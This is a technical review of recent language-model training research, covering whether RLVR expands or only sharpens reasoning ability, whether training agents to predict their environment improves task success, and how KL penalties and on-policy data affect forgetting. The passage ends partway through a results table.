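A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by SFT on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested. The network was therefore capable of more, and copying a stronger model's reasoning can extend the range of problems a model solves even where RLVR on the model's own attempts doesn't.

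More recent results confirm that ordinary RLVR adds little at large k, but they show less narrowing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by only 0.5 percentage points.

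The researchers' own method raised pass@k by 9.8 points over the starting models. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts and had a teacher model write solutions to 20 of them. They then trained the model on those solutions and applied GRPO. The teacher's solutions give GRPO some successes to reinforce. But copying a stronger model can raise pass@k by itself, so the gain isn't evidence that rewards alone can raise it.

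### Are the base model's extra successes lucky guesses?

With enough attempts, a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random in that range would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Some of the base model's advantage at large k could come from lucky guesses.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared the Qwen2.5 32B base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RLVR, and used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge the solutions. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but on CoT-Pass@K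 the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024.

The advantage was less clear on two easier tests, MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model needed only a few attempts. RLVR did not improve performance on Minerva. Wen and colleagues think this is because Minerva contains many physics problems and its answers are less standardised, while the RLVR model had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

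Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some solutions themselves. Among the hardest AIME problems that each model solved, the base model produced at least one valid solution for five of six, excluding an ambiguous case, and the RLVR model did so for four of six. This sample is very small. The automatic judge used by Wen and colleagues covered far more solutions, but it required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so it may have rejected sound solutions that skipped steps. They ran the judge several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

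Programming gives clearer evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found that the curves also cross in programming, although their starting models for it had already been post-trained. So lucky guesses may explain much of the crossing on the AIME, but they can't explain all of it.

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely even though the reward depends only on the answer. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while faulty reasoning does so 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26. In a large group, attempts with correct reasoning get an average weight of about +1.46 and those with faulty reasoning get about −0.36, so training makes correct reasoning more common. But the proof assumes that some attempts already use correct reasoning,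 so it is compatible with the claim that RLVR only makes existing solutions more likely.

### Harder problems and longer training

Another objection is that the usual tests leave little room for new skills to show. If a base model can already solve nearly every problem in a few hundred attempts, RLVR can't make many more solvable. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, call this the reranking illusion. On a test that mixes easy and hard problems, the average can hide new skills on the hard ones. A fairer test would use problems that the starting model almost never solves.

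Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built such a test from Manufactoria, an old puzzle game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. The researchers wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for them, so a model couldn't have learned the solutions during pretraining. In the puzzle family they studied most closely, the program has to accept tapes that contain a particular sequence of colours. Qwen3 4B Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning.

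Rewarding only complete solutions didn't work at first, because every attempt failed and GRPO had nothing to learn from. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding the model for the share of test cases its program passed. This reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of the programs fully correct, but it made it possible to switch to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for roughly another 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

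At 768 attempts per step, the slow phase took about 350,000 attempts. A developer who stopped after 400 steps would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task. This supports the argument that some RLVR runs end too early. However, in the run that Yue and colleagues followed, longer training lowered pass@256, so extra steps don't guarantee new abilities. Extra steps help when the reward can detect and reinforce the first rare successes.

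The starting model may have been able to solve the puzzles occasionally despite scoring 0% at k = 128, since zero successes in 12,800 attempts is consistent with an average success rate of about 0.02%. Even so, a user couldn't have got a solution from it in a reasonable number of attempts. The starting model was also already instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows what reinforcement learning added to earlier post-training, not directly what it would add to a base model.

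Sun and colleagues also ran tests with a different set of programming problems, which simulate bouncing balls. Training carried over to harder versions and to combinations of practised skills, but mostly not to problems that called for a different kind of solution, such as recognising that a ball's path repeats exactly. *OMEGA* reports less transfer in mathematics. Reinforcement learning made models much better at single skills, raising accuracy on one kind of polygon problem from 13% to about 80%. But it helped them combine skills only when the skills were closely related and well practised, and accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most cases.

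### Learning to combine skills

The most detailed evidence for new skills comes from tasks that require a model to combine operations it already knows. Yuan and colleagues made up 25 functions that transform strings of text and gave them meaningless names. One might reverse a string and another might double each letter, so applying both to "abc" gives "ccbbaa". They first taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions. They tested the model on functions that hadn't appeared in the reinforcement learning stage.

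| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The model in the first row solved up to about 90% of single-function problems. If it had applied one function after the other with the same reliability, it would have solved about 81% of the two-function problems. It solved fewer than 25%, so combining functions was a separate skill that it hadn't learned.

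The second row, rejection fine-tuning, matters for comparing prediction with goal pursuit. The model generates solutions, the researchers keep the correct ones, and the model trains on them with the ordinary next-token loss. This method used the same problems as reinforcement learning but produced much worse results. One important difference is that in rejection fine-tuning the model learns only from successes, while reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely.

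Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found a similar difference in a small model whose training data they knew completely. They pretrained it on chains of symbol replacements, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. Reinforcement learning first made the individual replacements more reliable. The model then began to merge several replacements into one valid step and reused these shortcuts on other problems. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model quickly at first but then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts.

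The main result also held for an existing language model, Qwen3 4B, on problems about simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model could find valid shortened solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. The starting model may already have been able to produce some of them, but only with far more attempts.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always teach a model to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with several linked parts. If the earlier SFT data included two-part problems, reinforcement learning improved performance on problems with three to five parts. If the data covered only the separate skills, performance didn't improve. The paper notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. A likely reason for the difference is that Yuan and colleagues started with easier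 problems. Theirs combined two functions, so some attempts could succeed by chance, while a model that has never combined skills may almost never solve problems with three or more parts.

Practice on combined problems does seem to matter. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), which tested models on operations such as inserting an item into a list, also found that reinforcement learning on isolated skills wasn't enough to teach models to combine them. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Reinforcement learning on these two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. These are average accuracies, so the models may have improved partly by becoming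 more reliable on problems they could already solve.

What a model learns can also depend on the structure of the solution. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Reinforcement learning improved performance on problems with more numbers and on solutions with structures that hadn't appeared in training. Models learned expressions with two similar-sized halves earlier than long, lopsided ones, and some lopsided forms remained difficult throughout training.

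### When does greater reliability become a new skill?

The dispute depends partly on what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a split between researchers who think RLVR adds skills the base model lacks and others who think it brings out abilities the model already had. Both descriptions can fit the same change. Suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now often solve a problem it almost never solved before.

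Reinforcement learning can add skills in a practical sense, such as solving a problem that the starting model couldn't solve in a thousand attempts. A stricter definition, which counts a solution as new only if the base model gave it a probability of exactly zero, would exclude almost every case, because language models give almost every sequence of tokens some probability. The best evidence for new skills comes from artificial tasks and models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the successful experiments used partial rewards or suitable practice problems. Ordinary RLVR on standard mathematics problems has mostly made existing solutions more reliable.

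### High scores and text prediction

Reward training is now a standard part of building strong reasoning models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as central to systems developed from 2024 to 2026, including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. These models score highly on difficult problems, but the tests check only whether an answer is correct, not how well the models predict text.

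If 40% of students make the same sign error in an algebra problem, a model that gives the correct next line a probability of 99.9% will almost always solve the problem but will be bad at predicting what students write.

A high pass@k isn't evidence of good text prediction either. A model can achieve one by occasionally producing a correct solution, even if it doesn't produce each solution or mistake as often as people do.

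## Does learning to predict an environment help an agent act in it?

An agent that can predict what a command will do can avoid commands that fail. Several groups have therefore trained agents to predict their environment's responses, either in addition to rewarding them for completing tasks or instead of it. The agents usually get better at the tasks. But in a controlled test from September 2026, most of the improvement remained when the training taught the agents to make wrong predictions, so better prediction may not be the main cause.

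### A theorem about capable agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its behaviour must encode a model of its environment. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always sees the full current state, and that it can get from any state to any other. From a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. The theorem applies to any agent whose probability of success, on every goal up to depth n, is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

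In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door with an unknown probability P. The agent meets its goal if it first turns left and the door then opens at most k times in 100 presses, or if it first turns right and the door then opens more than k times. A competent agent bets on the more likely outcome, so its first turn shows which outcome that is. If P is 0.7, a perfect agent turns right when k is well below 70 and left when k is well above it. Repeating the choice with different values of k reveals P without anyone looking inside the agent or asking it for a forecast.

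An imperfect agent may switch sides at the wrong value of k, so the estimate of P has an error. The theorem limits this error to

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the limit is 0.22 at a depth of 11 and 0.07 at a depth of 101. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it meets the condition for deep enough goals. However, the agent may know almost nothing about rare events. If P is 0.001, the limit at a depth of 101 is about 0.005, which is five times P.

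Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent doesn't need an environment model if it only pursues goals that its next action must achieve. For example, to open a door with its next action, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

The original proof covers only agents that never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, provided δ is below 0.5, and to environments that the agent sees only in part. Agents may not need to meet the theorem's competence condition exactly, either. In an experiment by Richens and colleagues with 20 states and five actions, the agent violated the condition by failing some goals completely. The probabilities they recovered from its behaviour still became more accurate as it learned to handle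 deeper goals.

The theorem leaves many questions about language models unanswered. A computer terminal has an enormous number of possible states, and an agent rarely meets exactly the same one a hundred times. Richens and colleagues also point out that the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model of the environment, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent with a good model will be competent, since the agent can still plan badly and fail. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites the theorem in support of training agents to predict, but if every competent agent has a model, as the theorem implies, rewarding an agent for completing tasks should eventually produce one too. Experiments are needed to find out whether separate training on prediction produces one faster.

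### Ways to train an agent to predict

The simplest method uses the environment's responses, which developers usually leave out of the loss. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, consider this wasteful. In their tests with Qwen3 8B, often fewer than 15% of attempts at terminal tasks succeeded, but failed attempts also contain error messages and file listings that show how a terminal behaves. They therefore add the ordinary next-token loss on the terminal's output:

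total loss = GRPO loss on the agent's tokens + 0.05 × prediction loss on the terminal's tokens.

The model already computes probabilities for the terminal's tokens, so the extra loss adds almost no computation. Its weight has to be small, however, because prediction and goal pursuit compete at high weights. At a weight of 0.1, the agent stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2, some runs collapsed into issuing commands whose output was easy to predict but didn't help with the task.

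A second method rewards the model for predictions that have the right meaning. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), the model reads the history and an action, reasons about the action's effect and writes a prediction of the next observation. A separate program compares the meanings of the predicted and real observations. GRPO then trains the model with a reward of 1 if the two are similar enough and 0 otherwise, so the exact wording matters less than under a next-token loss.

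The model can also learn from a teacher, which is a copy of the model with the real next observation in its prompt. The model's own prompt doesn't include that observation, and the model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of the prediction.

Other methods combine prediction with the task reward. *EnvRL* (2026) trains the agent to predict the next state and to work out which action led from one state to another. *Role-Agent* (2026) gives an action more credit for a success if the agent correctly predicted the action's results, because otherwise the success may have been luck. An agent that fails the task gets no credit for good predictions.

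### Gains in task success

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* tested its method with Qwen2.5 7B on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating an apple, and with Qwen3 8B on τ²-bench, in which the agent handles customer service requests. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| SFT on next observations | 2.8% | 27.9% |
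| Reward for predicting next observations | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Reward for task success | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| SFT on next observations, then reward for task success | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| Reward for prediction, then reward for task success | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Rewarding predictions more than doubled success on ALFWorld, although the model never received a reward for completing a task. SFT on the same data made the model worse at acting, possibly because the SFT examples contained no reasoning, so the model practised answering without thinking first. The model also lost more general knowledge after SFT, with its score on a corrected version of MMLU falling by 10.1 points, compared with 2.4 after rewards for prediction.

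Next-token loss can raise task success when it is given a small weight and combined with rewards for acting. Shrivastava and colleagues added it to GRPO, and success on 100 new tasks similar to the training tasks rose from 54.9% to 63.7% for Qwen3 8B and from 60.3% to 65.0% for Qwen3 14B.

The paper also reports that the method nearly doubled the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder public test, but few attempts succeeded even then. In 445 attempts (five at each of 89 tasks), the 8B model went from 12 successes to 23, and the 14B model from 23 to 48. A third model, which had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations, went from 34 to 35. Prediction training may therefore add less when an agent has already seen many examples of good work in a similar environment.

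### Qwen-AgentWorld

The Qwen team applied prediction training on a much larger scale in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, released in June 2026. They collected more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines, web browsers and Android phones. They trained their environment models in three stages. The first continued pretraining on interaction records, the second used SFT to teach the models to reason before predicting, and the third rewarded accurate predictions.

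To test whether learning to predict helps a model act, the team applied the reward stage to a 35-billion-parameter model that had received only general SFT. In each exercise, the model read an action and predicted the environment's response without using tools. The team then tested the model on seven sets of multi-step tasks with no further training.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
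| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday digital work) | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (calling software functions) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The model improved on all seven, including the last three, whose kinds of task were absent from the prediction training.

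The team also checked whether training improved the model's predictions while it was acting. They searched its reasoning on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for explicit predictions and compared them with what happened. The share that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3% after training. However, each model made predictions about situations that its own actions had created, so the trained model may have faced situations that were easier to predict.

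In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list on a server that runs the mail program Postfix. Postfix rejected messages to the list because the list's addresses weren't in its table of known recipients. Before prediction training, the agent predicted that a routing rule would solve the problem, and it tried one routing setting after another until time ran out. After training, the agent predicted that Postfix would check the table before any routing rule, so it added the addresses there and passed all the tests.

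The team regards the rise in accuracy as direct evidence that the gains come from predicting before acting. The example fits that explanation, but the study has no comparison model that received the same amount of reward training without correct information about environments. The standard version of Qwen3.5 35B, which the team used elsewhere in the study, scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval and 47.9 on QwenClawBench without this prediction training. The model with the training scored about the same, so other kinds of post-training can apparently produce similar gains on these two tests.

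Prediction can also help when a separate model does the predicting. The team trained the standard 35-billion-parameter model on everyday digital tasks simulated by their largest environment model, which has 397 billion parameters. Its score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench. When a general-purpose Qwen model was the simulator, training barely changed the scores (66.7 and 47.8), so the quality of the simulation mattered.

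But a less realistic simulation can be more useful. For search tasks, the team told the simulator to invent a fictional world and to leave full answers out of the search snippets. The agent learned to open more pages and scored 50.3% on WideSearch, compared with 45.6% for an agent trained with a live search engine. The agent trained on live search opened fewer pages because the real snippets often gave it enough information.

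### What happens when the predictions are wrong?

Training can change a model's behaviour in ways that have nothing to do with what the examples teach. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, separated these effects by deliberately spoiling the prediction targets. They compared four versions of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct:

- an untrained version;
- a version rewarded when its prediction resembled the true next observation;
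- a version rewarded when its prediction resembled a real observation from some other point in the data (a mismatched target);
- a version whose reward depended on a coin flip.

The three trained versions had the same prompts, number of steps and training settings. Che and colleagues tested each version with 64 attempts per ALFWorld task, first with a prompt that listed every possible action and then without the list. They also had another language model judge each version's predictions for 1,200 new situations.

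| Version | Correct predictions | Pass@1, actions listed | Pass@64, actions listed | Pass@1, no list | Pass@64, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| True targets | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% | 52.9% |
| Mismatched targets | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% | 70.8% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 74.1% |

With the actions listed, training on true targets raised pass@1 by 25.8 points. Mismatched targets produced 89% of that gain, even though they made the model's predictions much worse than before training, and random rewards produced 73%. Correct information about the environment therefore accounts for 11% or 27% of the improvement in this test, depending on the comparison. It made no clear difference to the share of tasks the agent could solve in 64 attempts, and the model trained with random rewards did best on that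 measure.

Without the list, the agent had to write a valid action itself. The version trained on true targets did worst of the three, although knowing how the environment responds might be expected to help more here. The environment couldn't carry out 65% of that version's actions, compared with 50% for the version trained on mismatched targets. Che and colleagues don't establish why.

The same pattern appeared when the model learned from a teacher that had seen the true observation. With the actions listed, pass@1 was 29.3% with the right observation in the teacher's prompt and 26.7% with a wrong one. In ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments, true targets raised prediction accuracy from 36.7% to 71.7%, while mismatched targets cut it to 10.1%. Pass@64 was 9.5% for the untrained model, 11.5% with true targets, 14.5% with mismatched ones and 16.0% with random rewards. The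 ScienceWorld comparison is less informative because these scores are low and every version succeeded in fewer than 2% of single attempts.

### Why training helped anyway

The untrained model often failed for simple reasons. In ALFWorld, 63% of its steps produced no executed action, even though it was given a list of possible actions, and 25% of its steps repeated the same cycle. After training with any of the three rewards, steps with no executed action fell to between 14% and 20%, and repetition fell to between 2% and 3%. All three trained versions also compared alternative actions more often in their reasoning.

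Che and colleagues then examined 710 fixed points in the game. The model trained on true targets favoured the real next observation over a false one far more strongly than the model trained on mismatched targets. The average difference in log odds was 9.19, equivalent to odds about 10,000 times as high. Despite this large difference in what they had learned about the environment, the two models chose similar actions after reasoning.

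In one example, the model trained on mismatched targets was holding an apple in front of an open microwave. It wrongly predicted that it couldn't heat the apple there because the apple wasn't inside. It considered the stove, decided to try the microwave just in case, and succeeded. In the Postfix example, by contrast, a correct prediction led to the solution. A few reasoning traces can illustrate either account, so the comparisons between groups are better evidence.

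It is surprising that random rewards help, because they are unrelated to the response. The weights that GRPO assigns therefore average out to zero over many groups and push the model in no consistent direction. The training objective also contained a small bonus for more varied output. This bonus does push in a consistent direction, so it might explain why the model repeated itself less and considered more options. A run with random rewards and no bonus would test this.

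The link between a prediction and its reward also had some effect. When Che and colleagues shuffled the rewards among each group's responses, pass@1 fell from 37.3% to 28.4% with true targets. With mismatched targets, pass@1 fell from 34.6% to 31.7%, while prediction accuracy rose from 27.3% to 49.6%. A mismatched target is still a real ALFWorld observation, so rewarding similarity to it may teach the model what such observations generally look like, while teaching the wrong result for each action.

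*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* had also included a control, with a different result. Rewarding the model only for using the right format raised success on ALFWorld from 13.0% to just 15.1%. The paper concludes that its gains come from learning about the environment.

The two controls may differ because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses. If a model already uses the right format nearly every time, all the responses in a group usually earn the same reward and the model hardly changes. With coin flips, all eight responses in a group earn the same reward less than 1% of the time, so the model keeps changing. The format control may therefore have underestimated how much training alone can do.

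### How far the result extends

In their audit, Che and colleagues used only Qwen2.5 models, which date from 2024. They cite earlier findings that uninformative rewards can improve scores on reasoning tests, but don't check whether such rewards help agents built on other model families. They also report only one trained model per condition, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

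Their one test outside text games used VisualWebArena, in which an agent works from screenshots of websites. Random rewards raised the pass@64 of Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 34.8% to 39.8%, or 10 more tasks out of 201, with a plausible range of 1 to 19. The test had no version with true targets, so it doesn't show whether correct predictions would have helped more.

A model that usually fails to produce a working action can improve a great deal just by repeating itself less. A stronger agent has fewer such mistakes to fix, so accurate predictions might help it more. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* offers some support for this. On τ²-bench, rewarding prediction substantially helped Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters but did little for Qwen2.5 7B. The paper suggests that the weaker model couldn't use what it had learned to make better decisions.

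The audit also doesn't explain the results of Shrivastava and colleagues. They compared two agents that had both received 500 steps of GRPO on the same tasks, so any general benefit of reward training should have appeared in both. The agent that also learned to predict terminal output still did better. This is stronger evidence for prediction than a comparison with an untrained model, but the extra loss could help in some way that doesn't depend on correct content. Training on mismatched terminal output would test this.

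Evidence from a simpler setting also favours prediction. Che and colleagues report that Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the state of a Rubik's cube, and that the more accurately the models represented the cube internally, the more they gained from later reward training. Together, these studies suggest that learning to predict can help agents, but a rise in task success after prediction training isn't enough to show that prediction helped.

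### Does rewarding task success change prediction?

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested whether training an agent to complete tasks affects how well it predicts its environment. They measured their models' loss on the terminal output in 2,168 recordings of a larger model, Qwen3 32B, working in a terminal. To achieve a low loss, a model had to predict the results of another agent's commands.

GRPO alone barely changed the loss, although it made the agents much more successful. Qwen3 8B, for example, went from solving 34.2% of the new tasks similar to its training tasks to 54.9%. The researchers used no KL penalty in their standard runs, so nothing in the objective protected the model's predictions. Reward training still didn't cause the kind of damage here that Li and colleagues found when they measured how well RLHF models predict ordinary documents, but it didn't improve prediction either.

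Adding the prediction loss to training improved how well models predicted their environment. For Qwen3 14B, the loss fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on tasks similar to the training tasks (perplexity fell from 1.27 to 1.07). On less familiar tasks, it fell only from 0.39 to 0.31, so part of what the model learned was specific to the environments it had trained in.

So an agent can become much better at its tasks without becoming noticeably better at predicting what it will see. The theorem applies to agents that perform close enough to optimally on a wide range of goals, so this result doesn't contradict it. These agents still failed most of the harder tasks, and they may already have known enough about terminals to solve the easier ones. The result comes from one study of Qwen3 models in a single kind of environment, and longer training on more varied tasks could have a different effect.

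## Which fine-tuning choices preserve prediction, and which favour goals?

The agents that Shrivastava and colleagues trained without a KL penalty got much better at their tasks and still predicted terminal output as well as before. Other post-trained models have become less varied, less well calibrated or worse at predicting people. Some of this difference comes from choices developers make during training, and some of the damage can be repaired afterwards. Few studies change one choice at a time and measure perplexity on ordinary documents, so most evidence concerns related abilities, such as calibration and scores on older tasks.

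### How strong to make the KL penalty

Before reward training starts, a developer chooses β, the weight of the KL penalty, which can be zero. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, then as β shrinks towards zero, the best distribution approaches the starting model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. In the square-of-9 example, where the model starts with probabilities of 0.4 for 3, 0.2 for −3 and 0.4 for a wrong answer, it would end up answering 3 two thirds of the time and −3 one third of the time. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this filtered distribution as the natural target of RLVR. If β is exactly zero, the objective no longer favours this distribution over others that give only correct answers.

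Some researchers recommend dropping the penalty anyway because they consider it too conservative for training long chains of thought. Dropping it rarely lowers scores on the trained task. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), GRPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B on five sets of mathematics problems from 41.5% to 53.4% with the penalty and to 54.0% without it. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that changing or removing the penalty moved the average accuracy of a model that reasons about images by at most 0.2%.

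A small penalty may help in some cases. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) varied the penalty on low-entropy tokens, where the model is already fairly sure what to write. The model scored 26.6 on the coding test LiveCodeBench v5 without a penalty, 29.4 with a penalty weight of 0.001 and 26.2 with a weight of 0.005. Without the penalty, its entropy dropped quickly and its text became repetitive. With the larger weight, it learned more slowly.

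These studies mostly test the skill that the reward targets. *APO* (2025), which trained models on both images and text, also tested other skills. Without the penalty, the model showed the trade-off that the theory predicts: it learned reasoning tasks faster and did better on them, but its training was less stable and it did worse on general benchmarks.

The evidence is still limited. These comparisons count correct answers and don't measure perplexity, and the differences are often small enough to be due to chance. In the test by Yue and colleagues, a weak penalty even lowered pass@128.

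### Learning from the model's own outputs

Developers also choose whether a model learns from its own attempts (on-policy data), as in reinforcement learning, or from answers that someone else wrote, as in most SFT. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested how this choice affects forgetting. They used SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty to train copies of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They tried dozens of settings so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They then gave the models six tests, unrelated to the new task, of general knowledge, common sense, programming and following instructions.

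Scores on the unrelated tests hardly changed when the model learned the new task with GRPO, but fell when it learned with SFT. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a large loss on the unrelated tests.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the tuned model, measured only on prompts from the new task. It averages over the starting model's answers, so it equals the extra log loss the tuned model would have when predicting those answers. (The penalty in reward training averages over the tuned model's answers instead.) So a model that could still predict the starting model's answers on the new task had usually kept its other skills too. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

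This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment with a small image classifier, and 71% in language models. Lambert cites the 96% figure without mentioning that it comes from the toy experiment.

The toy experiment also helps explain why reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than SFT. The classifier first learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. It then trained only on digits, and any label with the right parity (odd or even) counted as correct. Since each digit had several correct labels, the researchers could calculate which ones were closest to the classifier's existing predictions. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT can therefore preserve old skills if its examples are close to what the model would already produce.

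A comparison of four methods on the chemistry task supports this. Training the model only on its own correct answers caused roughly as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, which used correct answers from the SFT data and wrong answers from a different model, caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT. The amount of forgetting depended on whether the model learned from its own outputs, and penalising wrong answers made little difference.

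The source of the answers used in fine-tuning matters. For the question asking for a number whose square is 9, removing the wrong answer from the starting distribution gives a KL divergence of 0.51, calculated as in the penalty. Fine-tuning on examples whose answer is always −3 would also make the model right every time, but the divergence would be 1.61.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reward training converges to the correct policy with the smallest divergence from the starting model. In this example, it would keep the 2-to-1 ratio between 3 and −3. But Sinha and colleagues derived a drift that raises the ratio to about 8 to 1 by the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%. The results probably differ because the proof treats training as a series of exact fits to the filtered distribution, while real algorithms take small gradient steps. Even after the drift,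 the divergence is only 0.59, far below the fine-tuned model's 1.61.

These results fit the pattern in Olmo 3, where SFT on other models' reasoning removed most of the variety and reinforcement learning alone removed little. But Shenfeld and colleagues' language models had 3 billion parameters and were already instruction-tuned, and the researchers measured benchmark scores, not perplexity. They also don't know why a large shift on the new task damages other skills, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

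Training a model only on its own correct answers can also limit what it learns, as Yuan and colleagues found when they taught a model to combine functions.

### Mixing ordinary text into reward training

A KL penalty covers only answers to the training prompts, and on-policy data come from the same prompts. To protect predictions about other text, a developer can keep training on that text. Ouyang and colleagues did this with InstructGPT in 2022, using the objective

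average reward − β × KL(tuned model, starting model) + γ × average log probability of pretraining text.

The last term is the ordinary prediction objective, and γ sets its weight. Adding it greatly reduced the drops in scores on standard benchmarks, and people liked the answers about as much as before. Strengthening the KL penalty instead lowered the reward and never fully reversed the drops on two reading tests. This is evidence that the two methods protect different things, but it comes from GPT-3, which is now several generations old.

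More recently, Shrivastava and colleagues similarly added a lightly weighted prediction loss on terminal output to GRPO, which improved both prediction and task success. Their result concerns terminals, so it doesn't show how well a mix would preserve prediction of books or news. A developer could test this by training a current reasoning model with and without ordinary text in the mix, then measuring the perplexity of both versions on new documents.

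### Training on whole distributions of answers

SFT usually gives a model one good answer to each prompt. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on many answers from the same source. A training sequence might describe an opinion survey and then list one person's answers. Others contain poems in a given format or random draws from a set of numbers. The collection has more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, and the researchers kept some of these sources for testing.

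The loss is the same as in ordinary SFT. When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description, so it does best by matching its probabilities to how often each answer occurs. It should then adjust its forecast as it sees more answers from the same source. The researchers trained on the data only once, because a model that memorised the answers would become too confident.

The Spectrum-tuned models were trained from the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. The table compares them with the base models and the developers' own post-trained versions, averaged over the three families. Losses are divided by the Spectrum-tuned model's loss, so 1.19 means 19% higher. The divergence is zero when the model's distribution of answers matches the target exactly.

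| Measure | Base | Post-trained | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on multiple-choice answers | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
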